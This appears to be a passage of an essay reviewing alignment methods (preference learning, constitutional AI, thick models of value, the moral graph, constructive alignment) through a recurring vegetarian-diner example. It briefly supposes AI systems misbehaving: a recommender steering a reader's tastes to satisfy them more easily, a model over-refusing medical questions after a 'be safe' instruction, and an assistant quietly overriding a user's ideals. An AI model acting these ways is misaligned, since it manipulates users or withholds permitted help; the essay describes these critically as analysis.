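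However, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, or how well it follows the user's instructions, rather than which answer they personally prefer. A rater who hates lentils can still judge that a lentil soup recipe is the more helpful answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the method teaches a system to approximate certain standards, and that people misdescribe it when they say it aligns the system with human preferences. This seems right, and it means that raters are making judgements they could give reasons for, but developers don't record those reasons.

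Developers also pool the choices of many raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the usual procedure amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in the voters' rankings. If most raters don't notice that a joke is demeaning, they will outvote the few who do, even if those few have the better reason.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out how researchers in the field think about values by reviewing 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four influential papers. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. But three of the four influential papers were about learning from human feedback, so the sample was likely to include many papers that used preferences. The reviewers classed only 3% of the papers as describing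 values in their social context, but they agreed with each other on this question only 52.8% of the time. The review is good evidence that researchers rarely explained what they meant by values, but weaker evidence of how they thought about them.

### Putting the reasons in writing

Developers can also write down what they want. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, they give a language model a short list of principles, and the model uses them to compare answers, replacing some of the human raters. A principle can include the reason that a comparison leaves out. If a principle tells the model to avoid recipes that require killing an animal, the model can work out whether to suggest steak grown from cells.

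Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that principles written in plain text can be interpreted in too many ways. They imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A principle of being helpful might support giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, add that a list of principles doesn't show which one applies when. For example, one project that collected principles from the public ended up with "The AI should be fun", which doesn't specify when it applies.

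These criticisms apply most to the short lists of 2022 and 2023. A longer document could explain why each principle matters and what to do when two conflict, much as judges do in their opinions. Edelman and colleagues also worry that developers can't check how a model interprets what they write, and a longer document wouldn't fix that. If developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the model may start refusing all medical questions. The reasons in the document are also those of its writers, and the model takes account of the second diner's own reasons only if she mentions them.

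### Preferences as evidence of reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should treat preferences as evidence of the values and reasons behind them. People often arrive at a preference by applying what philosophers call *thick* concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. If the second diner refuses beef because she thinks slaughter is cruel, a system that learns only that she refuses misses her reason.

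Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support the claim that people build preferences from reasons partly with research on how people construct preferences. That research shows that many preferences don't exist until someone asks for them, but not that people build them from reasons. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, people based their prices largely on the size of the prize, which is a poor reason to put a higher price on a bet they had just rejected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that reasons may not cause what people do, as some psychologists hold, but reply that reasons can still justify it. A system would then look for the reasons that best justify a person's choice, which may differ from those that led her to it. It would also need some view about which reasons justify which choices.

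They propose modelling human decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, then decide. Suppose a vegetarian less strict than the second diner goes to a friend's house for dinner, and the friend has forgotten she is vegetarian and made beef stew. She first evaluates her options under each concept that matters to her. The scores here are illustrative.

| Option | Kindness to animals | Courtesy to the host |
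|---|---|---|
| Eat the stew | 2 | 9 |
| Eat only the bread and salad | 9 | 5 |
| Ask for an omelette | 6 | 3 |

In the second stage, she combines these evaluations into one ranking as far as she can. The bread and salad beat the omelette on both counts, so she can rank those two without weighing anything. To compare the bread and salad with the stew, she has to weigh kindness against courtesy. If kindness has a weight of *w* and courtesy a weight of 1 − *w*, the stew scores 9 − 7*w* and the bread and salad score 5 + 4*w*, so she prefers the bread and salad if *w* is more than 4/11 (about 0.36). But she may have no settled weight, in which case her ranking has a gap. In the third stage, she chooses based on this ranking. She won't ask for the omelette, but if her ranking has a gap, she might choose either of the other options.

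If she eats the bread and salad, an observer who assumes that she has a complete ranking will infer that her *w* is above 0.36, even if she could just as easily have eaten the stew. The three-stage model can represent her hesitation. It also helps with new situations, since courtesy to a host is no longer a reason when she eats alone.

The proposed model of people's decisions would be harder to learn than a single utility function because many combinations of concepts, scores and weights lead to the same choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal which concepts people use. They suggest using language models, which have learned how people use words like "cruel". That would help a system understand what the second diner means when she calls slaughter cruel, but the system would still have to find out that she thinks so.

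### A waiter, a friend and an assistant

Suppose a system understands the second diner's reasons perfectly, and one morning she orders bacon. Her appetite conflicts with her ideal, and it isn't obvious which the system should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social roles, instead of with anyone's preferences. A waiter and a friend might know the same things about her, but their roles allow them to act on that knowledge differently. The waiter should bring her the bacon, though he should also have told her about the beef stock in the lentils. A friend she has asked to help her give up meat might say something first.

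They suggest several standards for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and it admits that some options are too different to rank. It respects the values behind a request and lets people change those values without manipulating them. It also considers everyone else, so if an angry user wants to hurt someone, it might refuse to help and try to dissuade them.

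This partly redescribes what developers were already doing, since raters already judge answers by standards such as harmlessness. The requirement that the people a system affects should agree on its standards is more demanding. People with different ideals will also disagree about roles. The woman who campaigned against the slaughterhouse may think that no decent assistant would help its manager cut costs, while the manager expects help with any lawful business. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that such people can still agree on rules they can all live with. If they do, the assistant would follow those rules, but the campaigner could still argue that they are wrong.

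### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want systems and institutions to use what they call thick models of value. These models limit what can count as a value and how values relate to each other, without specifying which values people should hold. They compare the models to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. A model might require a value to matter for its own sake, or a norm to be one that some community lives by. It might also record when one value improves on another. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to think in terms of respect for the other person, and so see when each matters more.

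One advantage of a thick model is that it would let people who disagree examine each other's arguments. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, their rankings look no different from those of people who disagree over pears and apples. A thick model would also record that the first group thinks free speech helps people find the truth, and that the second thinks harmful speech endangers people's safety and dignity.

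Edelman and colleagues also want thick models to distinguish values from addictions and passing fads. They point out that anyone who corrects preferences must bring in outside judgements, but thick models face the same dilemma. A person may spend three hours a day on an app because she enjoys her friends' company or because she can't stop, and a grammar of values won't settle which, or whether her friends' company is worth three hours. Even rules about form can exclude something important. If a model counts a norm only when a community already lives by it, it would leave out the rule proposed by the first person in a town to object to slaughter. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", and their most developed example is a study that three of them published the year before.

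### The moral graph

In that study, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

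GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made or people they admired, and what they or those people had paid attention to. It used the answers to write a "values card", which lists what the person attends to for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. One participant's card was about helping the girl find wiser and more experienced people in her life.

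GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues counted a new value as wiser if it clarified what had mattered about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered. When most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. This produced a *moral graph* of 85 values and 100 arrows, which the researchers used to rank the values.

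Almost everyone (97%) ended up with a card, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. The researchers also looked at 60 interviews in which people said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as more participants' judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. The result is encouraging, though it concerns one value on one topic.

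The agreement between participants is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have been responding to good storytelling, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could test this by writing equally good stories in which people change in the opposite direction. People's approval of their own cards is also weak evidence, since people in the choice blindness experiments readily defended answers they had never given. A stricter test would give some participants a stranger's card.

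The interviews may also have produced agreement by leaving out what people disagreed about. "Abortion is murder" is a slogan, but also a claim someone might argue for. The card records how its holder would treat a worried girl, and people who disagree bitterly about abortion may agree about that. If the only question is how a chatbot should talk to her, this is probably the right thing to record. But it would be the wrong way to read the second diner's letter to the council, because she was arguing that the killing is wrong, not describing what she pays attention to at dinner.

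Klingefjord and colleagues showed that people can make such a graph in about 15 minutes each and mostly find it fair. They left training a chatbot on the graph for later work, so their study does not show that such training would improve a chatbot's behaviour.

### Systems that change what people want

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that it is unrealistic to suppose, as we have so far, that a system learns about people's values without affecting them. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. This is evidence of an effect on mood, and it doesn't show that a feed can change someone's ideals. But a system that learns to satisfy preferences may learn to change them if that makes them easier to satisfy.

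Suppose an app recommends one book a day to a woman who loves difficult novels, and she likes 60% of its choices. If the app steered her towards thrillers, she would like only 40% for the first five days, but 95% after that. Over 30 days, she would like 18 books if the app left her taste alone and about 26 if it changed her taste. An app that learned to maximise the number of books she liked would turn her into a reader of thrillers.

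Kanwal and Tran therefore treat preferences as part of the situation that a system acts on. They write

(*x*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ *P*(· | *x*ₜ, θₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ),

where *x* is the state of the world, θ is what the person wants, *b* is what she believes, *a* is what the system does and *m* is how its designers let it present things. All three of the things on the left can depend on all five on the right. The system should try to improve the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. One limit is on conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. Another is on how far she would regret the course of events, judged by the preferences she ends up with.

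The pill that would end the second diner's objection to meat passes both of these tests. It would remove the conflict between her appetite and her ideal, and she would be glad afterwards that she had taken it. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and false beliefs. Those limits would be necessary, but her friend's argument about painless killing also changed what she wanted. To permit the argument and rule out the pill, a system has to consider whether she would be changing her mind for a reason. Kanwal and Tran take a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. As they point out, doing nothing always passes, so a cautious system might never do anything else. Under this rule, the friend might not have made her argument.

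Kanwal and Tran call their framework a sketch. It describes the problem more accurately than a fixed reward does, but it doesn't yet explain how a system could tell good changes from bad ones.

### The case for preference learning

A defender of preference learning can reply that these are objections to crude versions of it. A utility function can depend on whole histories as well as on what is on the plate, so it can distinguish between beef from a slaughtered animal and beef grown from cells. It can also give a low value to histories in which a pill ended the second diner's objection and a high value to those in which a good argument did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions over whole histories can represent things like keeping a promise, which a reward for each moment can't easily do. So it is too strong to say that a utility function can't take account of reasons.

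But if a utility function can depend on anything, it can assign high utility to whatever the diner did, like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. To rule that out, someone has to decide which features of a history might matter to her, which requires some idea of what her reasons could be. The defender has then accepted that a system must take account of reasons, and disagrees only about where to put them. The function also doesn't help anyone judge whether an argument is good, since it records only which arguments she would want to be persuaded by.

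The defender also replies that a system can be uncertain about what people want. Suppose an assistant is ordering the second diner's dinner and assigns a 70% chance to her welcoming steak grown from cells. Ordering the steak is worth 10 if she would welcome it and −20 if she wouldn't, ordering lentils is worth 4, and asking her first subtracts 1. Ordering the steak without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 7.2, so the assistant asks. This is an advantage, because the assistant didn't need a separate rule about consulting people.

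If the assistant were 98% sure, though, ordering without asking would be worth 9.4 and asking first about 8.9, so it would order without asking. The assistant leaves room for correction only while it is uncertain, and if it had seen her order from the same short menu for years, it might be sure for bad reasons. It also matters what the assistant is uncertain about. If it assumes that she has one fixed set of preferences, then when her friend persuades her to give up the painlessly killed beef, it will conclude that she never really wanted any. The Humean similarly attributed a hidden desire to her. The defender can let the assistant consider that an argument changed her mind, but the assistant would then need to understand what arguments do.

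For many tasks, taking account of people's reasons doesn't matter much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a simple reward is often good enough for shopping or travel plans, where people readily trade price against quality or time against comfort. Their argument is strongest for an assistant that someone relies on for years.

### Who decides which reasons count?

Under an alternative to preference learning, designers still make choices on other people's behalf. Whoever wrote the instructions for the moral graph's interviewer decided that it should look behind slogans and rules for something more personal. A participant who thinks the girl should follow her church's teaching may say that this *is* his reason, and that the interviewer was wrong to look for another. Designers who rely on comparisons make similar choices when they write instructions for raters, so neither approach is neutral.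 But a designer who sorts people's reasons into real values and mere slogans judges those people more personally.

The reasons people report may also be inventions. The waiter's test with the beef stock is a partial check. If a diner has said that she objects to killing animals but happily eats the lentils, knowing about the stock, the assistant should doubt the reason it recorded, or consider that she is less strict than she sounded. This check works less well if the assistant asks for reasons very often. People who justified a false answer at length later moved towards that answer, so the assistant may have helped to create some of the reasons it collects.

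The most serious risk is that a system which judges people's ideals may start to override them. Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant that asks what someone means by "healthy living" before making plans, in case she cares more about enjoying exercise than about the numbers on her watch. That would help her pursue her own ideal. They also suggest a more ambitious assistant that would help people develop their moral views. If such an assistant concluded that the second diner was wrong about animals and quietly stopped recommending vegetarian restaurants, she would never hear its argument, even if it was better than hers.

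If the system told her the argument instead, she could look for flaws in it or discuss it with her friend. But a persuasive system can also mislead people with arguments, and Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell real help with a moral decision from subtle manipulation. Until someone can answer that question, it is much easier to justify building an assistant that tells her about the beef stock than one that tries to stop her from minding it.
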